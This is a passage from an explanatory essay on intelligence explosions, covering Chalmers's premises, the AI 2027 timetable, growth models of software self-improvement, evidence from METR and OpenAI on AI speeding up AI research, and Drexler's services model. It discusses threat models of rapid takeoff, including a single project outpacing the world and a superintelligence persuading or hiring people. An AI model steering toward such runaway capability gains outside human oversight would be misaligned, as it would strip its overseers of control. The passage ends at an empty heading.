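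Another commenter doubts that intelligence amplification is the only sufficient skill. A system with superhuman powers of persuasion could get human AI researchers to help it, and one that made a lot of money could hire them. Both routes still depend on AI research, but people would do it.

### The argument in numbered premises

The philosopher David Chalmers worked out a version that does not treat intelligence as a single quantity. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, which means that a gain in G brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to create systems with G. H is some other capacity that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. A large enough increase in G must also always produce some increase in H. With AI research as G, the argument runs:

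1. People can build an AI that is better than they are at AI research, even if it is worse than they are at most other things.
2. Each such AI can build a successor that is better at AI research by at least the same proportion.
3. A good enough AI researcher can build a system with any other cognitive ability.
4. Nothing stops these systems, or the people who run them, from doing so.
5. General superintelligence will therefore follow from an AI that was at first superhuman only at AI research.

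The result depends heavily on the proportion in premise 2. If every generation is 10% better than the last, the 49th improvement takes the total gain past a hundredfold. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle within the process itself. But he points out that, among people, modest differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in results, since Alan Turing helped invent the computer and the average person invented nothing comparable.

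Premise 3 assumes less than it may seem to, because a system skilled at AI research does not need the other abilities itself. It could negotiate badly and still be able to train a system that negotiates well. Chalmers thinks premise 4 is the most likely to fail, because people might decide not to build such systems or might prevent others from building them. The systems might also not be disposed to create successors.

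### The AI 2027 sequence

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, gives a timetable based on this argument. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) provides the estimates for its later stages. It assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and estimates how long the remaining stages would take if the computing power used for training did not increase.

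| Milestone | Ability | Speed of AI software progress, compared with people alone | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the best coder's work in AI research | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the best researcher's whole job | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
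| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is vastly better than the best researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| General superintelligence | Is vastly better than the best person at every cognitive task | 2,000 times | | April 2028 |

A superhuman coder must write excellent code and finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of it as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing power.

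The dates are so close together because of the loop. People would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. At 25 times the normal speed, this would take nine months, and at 250 times, less than one month. The speed rises during the step, so the median forecast falls in between, at about four months. Altogether, about 118 years of human research would be done in 13 months.

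The same forecasters have since lengthened the first part of the timetable, moving the median date for a superhuman coder from 2027 or 2028 in their earlier model to 2032 in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The order of the milestones is unchanged. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect general abilities to improve alongside research skill, so they are forecasting what would happen if broad AI systems became especially good at AI research. This is a somewhat easier case than a purely narrow system.

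### Whether AI research is a narrow skill

AI research looks narrow in some ways. Researchers write their methods as code and test them on computers, without having to follow patients or handle materials. Many experiments end in a number that shows whether the new method did better than the old one.

Writing code is only part of AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland distinguish implementing experiments (coding, running and monitoring them) from selecting them (having ideas, setting priorities and interpreting results). Researchers often call skill at selection "research taste". Tests can grade code within seconds, but it may take years to learn whether a line of research was worth pursuing. The training methods that produced superhuman play at Go therefore suit implementation much better than taste.

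Developers could still find ways to train research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest asking a model to predict the result of an experiment before it runs. They also suggest withholding the past six months of data from a model and asking it which research directions from that period would prove most promising. The first exercise has a clear answer, but getting it requires running the experiment. The second doesn't require a new experiment, but its answer depends on experts' current opinions of recent work, which may change.

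Kokotajlo and Lifland give only a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will also be a superhuman researcher, or very close to one. They give a 25% chance that developers will need new training exercises but little extra computing power, and a 30% chance that the training will need much more computing power, perhaps because the AI has to practise on projects that last for years of its own time. They assign the remaining 30% to a scientific obstacle, such as a need to learn from far less data.

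The AI Futures Project's revised model also treats taste as a separate skill, and in its fastest simulations taste drives the explosion. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so progress can speed up without more experiments. The explosion continues only if taste improves quickly enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In some simulations it does not, and the explosion stalls until more computing power becomes available. By contrast, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats taste and engineering as one skill. METR, which evaluates AI systems, therefore uses the model to predict when automation will arrive but not how quickly AI would improve afterwards.

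AI research also calls for wide knowledge and some ability to organise. A superhuman coder has to match specialists in every area the company works on and understand what the scientist in charge wants. A superhuman researcher would also have to direct thousands of copies of itself. AI research is thus narrow only in the sense that engineering is, and it is much broader than chess. This breadth makes the first premise harder to satisfy, because a system with all the necessary skills will take longer to build, but it makes the third easier, because such a system would already have many of the abilities that a general superintelligence needs.

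### Amdahl's law

A missing skill can hold back the whole process, even if it accounts for little of the work. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the relevant point about computers in 1967. If a fraction f of a job becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 90 for coding and ten for other work. If AI does the coding 100 times faster, the coding takes 0.9 days and the project takes 10.9 days, so the whole project is only about nine times faster. Even if coding were instant, the other work would still take ten days. The table gives the speed-up of the whole project for different values.

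| Share of the work that speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

Once AI does most of the work quickly, automating more of the work helps far more than speeding up the part already automated. If AI does 90% of the work 100 times faster than humans, making that part instant raises the overall speed by less than 10%, while automating another 9% of the work at the same 100-fold speedup makes the whole job more than five times as fast as before.

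Kokotajlo and Lifland reach a similar conclusion by adding up several effects. They estimate that a superhuman coder would make the coding in AI research about 100 times faster but research as a whole only about five times faster, because the company would still have to wait for experiments and discuss the results. Amdahl's formula gives the same answer if coding makes up 81% of the work.

However, the formula assumes that people do not change how they work, and they probably would. Yudkowsky guesses that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster might make progress 50 times faster. For the formula to give 50, thinking would have to make up 98% of the work, leaving at most 2% for computers. Making the computers 1,000 times faster would then speed up research by only 2%, which is hard to believe. Yudkowsky's explanation is that researchers who thought so fast would switch to smaller experiments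 that finished sooner.

Better judgement can also reduce the part of the job that does not speed up. If it halved the number of experiments the 100-day project needed, both the coding and the other work would halve. The project would then take about 5.5 days instead of 100, making it 18 times faster. Amdahl's law is therefore a strong objection to an intelligence explosion that relies on coding alone, but a weaker one if the system also has superhuman judgement.

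### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, doubts that a single project could benefit this much from its own improvements. In 2014 he reviewed Bostrom's book on his blog, Overcoming Bias, and objected to the idea of a "local" explosion, in which one small project goes from weaker than a person to stronger than the rest of the world within weeks.

As in 2008, he starts from the premise that capable AI depends on many specialised components. A broadly capable system probably needs thousands of these "modules", and a system that is much better at innovation needs better versions of all of them. The rest of the world is already trying to improve such modules and shares its improvements by selling them. A project that kept its discoveries secret would give up the income from selling them. If it used AI to speed up its research, its rivals would do the same,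 so the feedback would give it little advantage.

Robin Hanson compares the idea to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal, and who might imagine it as a single object that a blacksmith could forge and wave about in the town square. Industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he makes a similar point about insects, whose intelligence he thinks lies mostly in doing many small things reliably in complicated surroundings.

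In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson lists fifteen reasons to doubt a local intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser (2016) reprints the list in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. The reasons include that overall design had made only a modest difference in 60 years of AI research, that better algorithms seem to depend on better hardware, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. When a reader complained that the works Hanson cites do not support such strong statements, Muehlhauser agreed.

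The best reply to the point about modules is that language models get most of their abilities from the same training procedure, so a better procedure can improve many of Hanson's modules at once. Companies also do not have to sell their best tools. OpenAI and Anthropic obtained some of their 2026 mathematics results with unreleased models. A company could use such a model for its own research before its rivals had anything as good.

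In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), Hanson also argues that the probability of a scenario like Yudkowsky's is much less than 1%, partly because it combines three rare things: a sudden advance, an advance that improves many abilities, and a powerful technology that one project keeps secret for long. But these may tend to occur together. If each has a one-in-ten chance and they are independent, all three occur in one case in 1,000. If half of all sudden advances also improve many abilities, the chance rises to one in 200. That is still unlikely, so the possible link between them only partly weakens Hanson's argument.

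Most of this concerns who would benefit from an explosion, though, not whether one could happen. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a passage in which Hanson himself expects the world economy to go through a transition in the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months. If a dozen companies automated AI research and traded the results, perhaps none would pull far ahead, but together they could still go from superhuman AI researchers to general superintelligence.

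### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible because no mind is intelligent by itself. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up in the wild never fully acquire language. In Chollet's view, most of our problem-solving ability is in our books, tools and institutions. It takes a whole civilisation to build a superhuman AI, and that AI would be no more able than a single person to build something greater than itself. He adds that feedback loops are common, such as better robots helping to make better robots, but that bottlenecks elsewhere keep their growth roughly linear.

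In the MIRI piece, Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but argues that it may not need much, or need long to get it. An AI might learn to control an octopus's body in three days rather than thirty years. He answers the objection that even geniuses do not take over the world by arguing that all humans have nearly the same brain design, so the differences between them reveal little about what other designs could do. The smartest chimpanzee's failure to build rockets did not show that humans would fail too. He also notes that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks, and that some feedback loops, such as a nuclear chain reaction, are extremely fast.

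Yudkowsky's main example is again AlphaGo Zero, but Go is a closed system and AI research is only partly closed. An AI could do most of the research on computers, but it would depend on others for chips, power and much of its data. Chollet's objection is therefore not a strong reason to doubt that an AI could get better at AI research. It is a stronger objection to the next step, building AIs for other jobs, because an AI would need evidence of how people and machinery behave to build a good negotiator or factory manager.

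### General superintelligence, or only a better AI researcher

Suppose each generation of AI builds a successor that is better at AI research. This process could lead to general superintelligence, or it could produce an extremely skilled AI researcher that cannot make AI much better at anything else.

The second outcome could result from how developers measure progress. A company's AI might try to raise its successor's scores on coding tests, formal proofs and small training runs, because a program can grade all of these. Each generation would score higher and be better at raising the next one's scores. Skills that the tests leave out, such as settling a dispute between two departments, may hardly improve, because even a brilliant AI researcher would have no quick way to tell whether a change had helped with them.

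A programming ability that increased itself without limit might not bring the ability to solve scientific or social problems, or to make peace. Chalmers calls this a "correlation obstacle". He considers it an open question how closely such abilities are linked, but suspects that enough of them would improve to make the intelligence explosion interesting.

Existing forecasts do not settle the question. Kokotajlo and Lifland's central estimate for the last step, from a superintelligent AI researcher to general superintelligence, is 95 years of human work, but their 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million. At 250 times normal speed, 2.4 years of work would take less than four days, so research skill would carry over almost at once. Even at 2,000 times normal speed, a million years of work would take 500 years, so the system would stay narrow for as long as anyone could plan for. The AI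 Futures Project calls its own model's translation from research skill to general ability "very rough".

Whether skill at AI research carries over to other skills probably depends on what the AI researcher improves. Suppose that learning to manage a factory takes 1,000 week-long trials in a real factory, one after another. That takes about 19 years, however fast the AI thinks. If the AI researcher finds a learning method that needs only a tenth as many trials, the time falls to about two years, and the same method might speed up learning many other skills. But if it only finds better ways to practise on tasks that a program can grade, learning to manage the factory still takes about 19 years.

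Developers could tell the two outcomes apart early by testing each generation on a skill that played no part in its training and counting how many examples it needs to learn that skill. If the number falls steadily from one generation to the next, the loop is improving learning in general, whereas if only the scores on graded tasks improve, the loop is producing a better specialist.

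## How fast a self-improvement loop would run

The speed of a self-improvement loop depends on how much research the improved system can do and on how much harder the next improvement is to find. In his 2014 book, Bostrom put both into one relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Once a seed AI does most of the work of improving itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, and faster than that if recalcitrance falls. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows by the same amount every month.

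The relation is hard to test because nobody has a unit for measuring intelligence, and one could explain any slowdown afterwards as a rise in recalcitrance. Economists who study research use a similar model with quantities they can estimate.

### The growth model

Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much work a fixed set of chips can do with it. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally good AI. Let R be research effort. The model is

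growth rate of S = k · R^λ · S^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers make progress 74% faster, and the rest of their effort goes into duplicated work and coordination. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.6, each doubling of S makes the next percentage gain 52% harder.

Human research effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. But if AI does all the research on fixed hardware, software that is twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to S and the growth rate varies as S^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. With the values above, each doubling of S makes research 1.74 times as productive and 1.52 times as hard, so the growth rate rises by about 15%.

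The table assumes that λ is 0.8 and that the first doubling takes six months.

| β | λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.71 times | 8 days | 19.8 months | 20.5 months |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.87 times | 1.7 months | 35 months | 46 months |
| 0.8 | 0 | The same | 6 months | 60 months | No limit |
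| 1.0 | −0.2 | 1.15 times | 21 months | 121 months | No limit |

When λ − β is 0.5, infinitely many doublings fit into about 20 months, because the doubling times in months, 6 + 4.24 + 3 + 2.12 + …, have a finite sum. This is called hyperbolic growth. When λ − β is −0.2, each doubling takes longer than the one before, but software still improves a thousandfold in ten years.

No real system could follow the series to its end. With λ − β at 0.5, the 20th doubling would take six hours and the 30th about 11 minutes, which is too short to test an idea on a large model. Software can also only improve so far, because any task takes some minimum amount of computation. The exponents may change too, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions like these to bend a hyperbolic curve into an S shape long before it becomes infinite, but they say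 nobody knows where the bend would come for AI research. A forecaster therefore needs to know both whether the loop accelerates at first and how many doublings happen before it slows down.

### Estimates of a software explosion

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to find out whether λ exceeds β in practice. They consider an AI that can do every part of AI research, and ask whether progress would then accelerate through better software alone. They call the ratio λ/β the returns to software research, or r. Acceleration requires r to be above one.

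Past growth gives a rough value for r. If software improved at a steady rate while research effort also grew at a steady rate, the extra effort must have exactly offset the extra difficulty, so r is the number of times software doubled for each doubling of research effort.

The estimate of r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, depends heavily on what counts as effort. Genewein and colleagues put the improvement in training efficiency at about threefold a year, or 1.6 doublings. Suppose the number of AI researchers doubles every year. If researchers are the only input, r is 1.6. If computing for experiments makes up half of research effort and grows fourfold a year, as computing for the largest training runs has, effort grows by 1.5 doublings a year and r is only about 1.1. Some estimates put the efficiency gain at sixfold a year, which would raise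 the two values of r to 2.6 and 1.7.

Eth and Davidson conclude that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. No company existed in which AI did the research, so they could not measure r in one and had to assume that returns would stay similar after automation. Their paper and its successor also share much of their evidence, since both draw heavily on estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), as Davidson acknowledges in the forum version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*.

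In that second paper, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated the explosion many times with different assumptions. They let the initial speed-up from full automation range from 2 to 32 times, and r from 0.4 to 3.6. They assumed that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient before it reached its limits. In about 60% of the simulations, more than three years of AI progress at the recent rate, from hardware and software combined, happened in less than one year. In about 20%, more than ten years of progress happened in that time.

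A rough calculation shows why the results vary so much. If software was improving threefold a year and the initial speed-up is eightfold, the middle of their range on a logarithmic scale, the first doubling takes 29 days. The calculation also sets λ to 0.6 and counts a tenfold gain in effective computing power as one year of ordinary progress, which is Genewein and colleagues' estimate of the recent rate.

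| r | Software doublings in the first year | Equivalent years of recent progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 1.0 | 13 | 3.8 |
| 1.2 | 27 | 8.2 |

Even when r is 0.8 and progress slows from the first month, the initial speed-up produces two and a half years of progress in one year. A small change in r then makes a large difference, and the available data are consistent with both 0.8 and 1.2. The 60% figure is best read as a summary of informed guesses.

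Because the model treats software as one number, these estimates also leave open whether the loop would improve every skill or only AI research.

### Whether experiments would hold the loop back

AI systems that do AI research have to test their ideas on the same chips they run on. If the hardware is fixed, better software can multiply the amount of thinking these systems do, but it doesn't add chips for experiments. Critics of the software explosion hypothesis consider this its main weakness.

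How much a fixed supply of computing power slows the loop depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Suppose both matter equally, so that R is proportional to √(L·C), where L is the amount of thinking and C is the computing power for experiments. If L grows in proportion to S and C stays fixed, R grows only as the square root of S, and the growth rate varies as S^(λ/2 − β). With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.3, the exponent falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the total time for all the doublings rises from 20 months to about 90. With β at 0.6, the exponent falls from 0.2 to −0.2, and progress slows down. If thinking cannot replace experiments at all, R stops growing once all the chips are in use, and progress slows for any positive β.

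Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have in the past made experiments and training runs more efficient too. If a training run needs half as much computation, the same chips can do twice as many runs or finish each one sooner. Both L and C then rise with S, which restores the original condition that λ must exceed β.

This reply works well for experiments of a fixed kind, such as training a model as good as last year's. It works less well if researchers must test each idea on a model as large as their best one, because companies have usually used efficiency gains to improve their best models, so training runs for those models have not become short. The dispute therefore depends partly on how often a result from a small model holds for a large one.

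The loop's speed also depends on how good today's experiments are. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, but points out that its researchers have often missed simple insights for years. If many such insights remain, a better thinker could make a lot of progress with the chips a company already has. He thinks a burst of advances like the one in mathematics is conceivable as soon as 2027.

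Past data are of limited help because the numbers of researchers and chips grew together, and no AI company had multiplied its research labour by ten while keeping the same chips. For a smaller change, *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools speed up engineering by 1.6 times but overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The overall speed-up is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, experiments also need computing power, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, with larger training runs and more data supplying the rest.

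### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the growth could last even if it began. Genewein and colleagues cite his 2024 paper, *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. That claim requires acceleration to continue through many rounds of improvement, and he thinks it needs far more evidence than a few years of rapid progress. He believes neither Chalmers's premise of proportionate gains nor Bostrom's discussion of recalcitrance provides that evidence.

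One of his reasons is that ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took about 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

The growth model suggests that this example is weaker evidence against an accelerating loop than it looks. Over those four decades chip density doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Ideas did become much harder to find, but each doubling of researchers still came with about five doublings of density, which gives an r of about 5. This figure overstates the researchers' contribution, since companies also spent far more on factories and equipment, and returns in chip design need not match returns in AI software. Still, evidence that ideas are getting harder to find shows only that β is positive,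 and the loop can accelerate with a positive β as long as λ is larger.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly steady gains in performance. If AI software behaves the same way, a thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings, would raise ability by ten equal steps, a much smaller change than "a thousand times better" suggests. The steps could still come faster and faster. In the table of doublings, the tenth takes eight days when λ − β is 0.5.

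This objection seems stronger to me than the one about ideas, and harder to answer with existing data.

Thorstad also disagrees with Davidson and Houlden less than their conclusions suggest. Three years of progress in one year would be startling, but might still fall well short of the sustained explosion that Thorstad rejects.

### What METR found at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the most direct evidence so far on whether such a loop has begun. Researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score.

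*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, summarises METR's overall judgement that the pace was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, and plausibly 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI, though people still directed the research.

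If overall progress doubled, effective research labour must have grown by much more, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She assumes that better software normally supplies two-thirds of progress and larger training runs one-third. Software must then improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total, since 1/3 + (2/3 × 2.5) = 2. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must increase by a factor of 2.5², or about six. Cotra's range is four to nine, but she settles on roughly ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing to maintain the new pace.

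Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model reported that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. That fits Cotra's estimate, but people judge their own productivity badly. METR (2026) had made this point in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey. Higher output also does not necessarily lead to more discoveries. A commenter on an analysis by Kwa, another METR researcher, says easier coding lets a team test more product ideas, but the team still finds good ones about as often as before.

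In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts, nostalgebraist suggests that the Anthropic speed-up could instead be a gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had made a year earlier. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents, which were then too weak to help much. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, as Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026).

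The shape of the curve could help separate these explanations. A single new training method should make the line steeper once, while a self-sustaining loop should make it steeper repeatedly. According to nostalgebraist, the public scores look roughly straight on both sides of the break, which favours a single change. This evidence is only weak, because the data are sparse and because Cotra argues that even a straight line at the faster pace requires a growing contribution from something.

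METR had better evidence than outsiders do, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The redactions cover the reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration and, according to thezvi, the analysis of bottlenecks. METR reported no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, which counts against the strictest view of experiments as a bottleneck, but outsiders can't check how it reached that conclusion. In a response printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this drawback, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, and said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

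AECI covers many kinds of task, so the faster growth is evidence that the models improved at more than one skill. But most benchmarks consist of checkable tasks, and one combined score can hide large differences between skills. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better on software engineering than their general score predicted, and worse on mathematics. The METR result therefore shows broad gains across checkable tasks, but it doesn't show how much the models improved at work that is harder to grade.

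### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models.

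The statement is a forecast by a company with access to the redacted evidence, and it adds no new measurement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold on observed progress.

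The threshold concerns the pace of progress and does not require AI to do all the research. METR had made this point in its May review, criticising Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially before research was fully automated. A company could also meet the threshold with models that were excellent at research and poor at much else, provided its overall measure of capability rose quickly enough.

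### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of measurement in November 2026. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text that developers have kept out of its training:

loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln p_i

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and p_i is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI measured the loss on its internal code and reported about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, these models gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%.

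In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall of 0.06 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

This does not mean that the models' abilities grew seven times as fast, because pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that produced most of the gains of 2024 and 2025. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Abilities thus improved rapidly by other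 means while the loss was falling slowly. The loss also has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. The level of that floor is unknown, and OpenAI expects small reductions in loss near it to bring larger gains in ability.

There is little evidence on record that AI caused the acceleration. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks ordinary causes could explain nearly all of it. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model released around March 2026 then combined two years of human research, and the company used computing power it already had for several larger runs, so the change would look sudden even if people had made every discovery.

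OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If it did not correct for this, scores from before and after the change are not comparable, which could distort the slow early trend and therefore the ratio of seven. thezvi doubts that a measurement artefact explains the curve's shape, but adds that there was little test text.

Pretraining loss is probably a better guide to general ability than a coding test, even though OpenAI measured it on code, because pretraining underlies everything a language model does. OpenAI links lower losses to advances in fields as different as mathematics and cybersecurity. But a developer could also lower the loss on code by training on more code, with little benefit elsewhere, so loss measured on ordinary prose would be better evidence. Kaplan (2026) published a similar falling curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities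 for pacing the frontier* and stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Loss can therefore fail to reflect the effects of the training that makes a model superhuman in one checkable domain.

### Tests of research skill itself

None of these measures directly tests whether AI can do the research on its own, which the growth model assumes. METR tried to test this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026), each further 1% improvement takes people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for an improvement of about 4%. The best model, Opus 4.8, managed about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Two older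 models made no real progress. The contest is a narrow and unusually well-measured piece of AI research, and volunteers had already found most of the easy gains. Anthropic's newer internal models might do much better.

Data from everyday work inside AI companies point the same way. Naam reports that models are 80% reliable on tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI, which suggests that benchmark gains overstate how close the models are to working alone. These results are consistent with METR's finding at Anthropic, because a model that handles short tasks reliably can greatly speed up a person who sets the tasks and checks the results.

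Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports a similar gap in Claude, which can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue. As long as people still have to make those choices, research effort cannot grow in proportion to S, so the doubling times in the growth model do not yet apply.

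## Joining specialists into a broadly capable system

A company could automate its research piece by piece, using one AI system to write code, another to run experiments and a third to judge the results, without needing a single system that can do all of it. People might automate a whole economy the same way and end up with AI that can do nearly everything, even though no single part of it is general.

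### Drexler's services model

K. Eric Drexler (2019) worked out this possibility in *Reframing Superintelligence*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He objects that studies of superintelligence usually picture it as the mind of a rational agent with its own goals. He starts instead from how people produce AI and what they use it for. Developers build AI systems through research and development, and the systems then perform tasks, which Drexler calls services. Translating text is one service, and reading X-rays is another.

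In the slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) argues that research and development is a collection of tasks, so AI can automate it. When AI automates AI research, the technology improves recursively and eventually produces comprehensive AI services (CAIS), which cover whatever people want done. Because these services include developing new services, Drexler says that "automated service development is general intelligence", and that "comprehensive" in CAIS serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI.

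Suppose a hospital wants to forecast how many ambulances it will need, and no existing service does this. One service turns the request into a specification, a second finds suitable data, a third trains a model and a fourth tests it. The hospital gets a new narrow system, and the four services can then be used for other customers. None of the four can forecast ambulance demand itself, and none needs a goal beyond its own task.

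In a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference, Drexler described agents as useful products rather than the centre of the system, so someone who wants an assistant to manage their affairs for a year could order one. Shah (2019) notes in a summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* that, under this model, an intelligence explosion could take AI past human abilities before anyone built a single AGI agent.

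In Bostrom's terms, each service has a small direct reach, but the collection has a very large indirect reach because it can build the services it lacks. Drexler's model divides the skills needed for AI research among many systems.

### Whether a unified agent would win

A single agent might outcompete a collection of specialized services because it can use everything it learns. Each time one service hands work to another, some information gets lost. For example, the hospital may have mentioned that a new district is about to open, but if the specification omits this, the service that tests the model has no reason to check for it. Developers can also train a single system on the final result, whereas they may have tuned each service only to its own test. And some jobs, such as making a company more profitable, are too open-ended to specify in advance. If these advantages are large, firms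 that use agents will beat firms that assemble services, and the service-based economy Drexler describes will not last long.

Drexler answers that a unified agent and a collection of services organise similar functions in different ways, so an agent offers no compelling value that services lack. For instance, a method that makes an agent better at planning could also improve a planning service. He also argues that services are the shorter path to superintelligence, so the first unified agent would have to compete with already highly developed services rather than with unaided people.

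This answer explains well what services could do in principle, but it says less about how hard it is to join them. Language models have since made this easier, in a way that doesn't fully support either side. The same general model can write the specification, find the data and test the result, so the parts share a language and much of their knowledge. But companies often still use the model as Drexler described, for separate tasks that begin with a request and end with a product.

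### What copies can share

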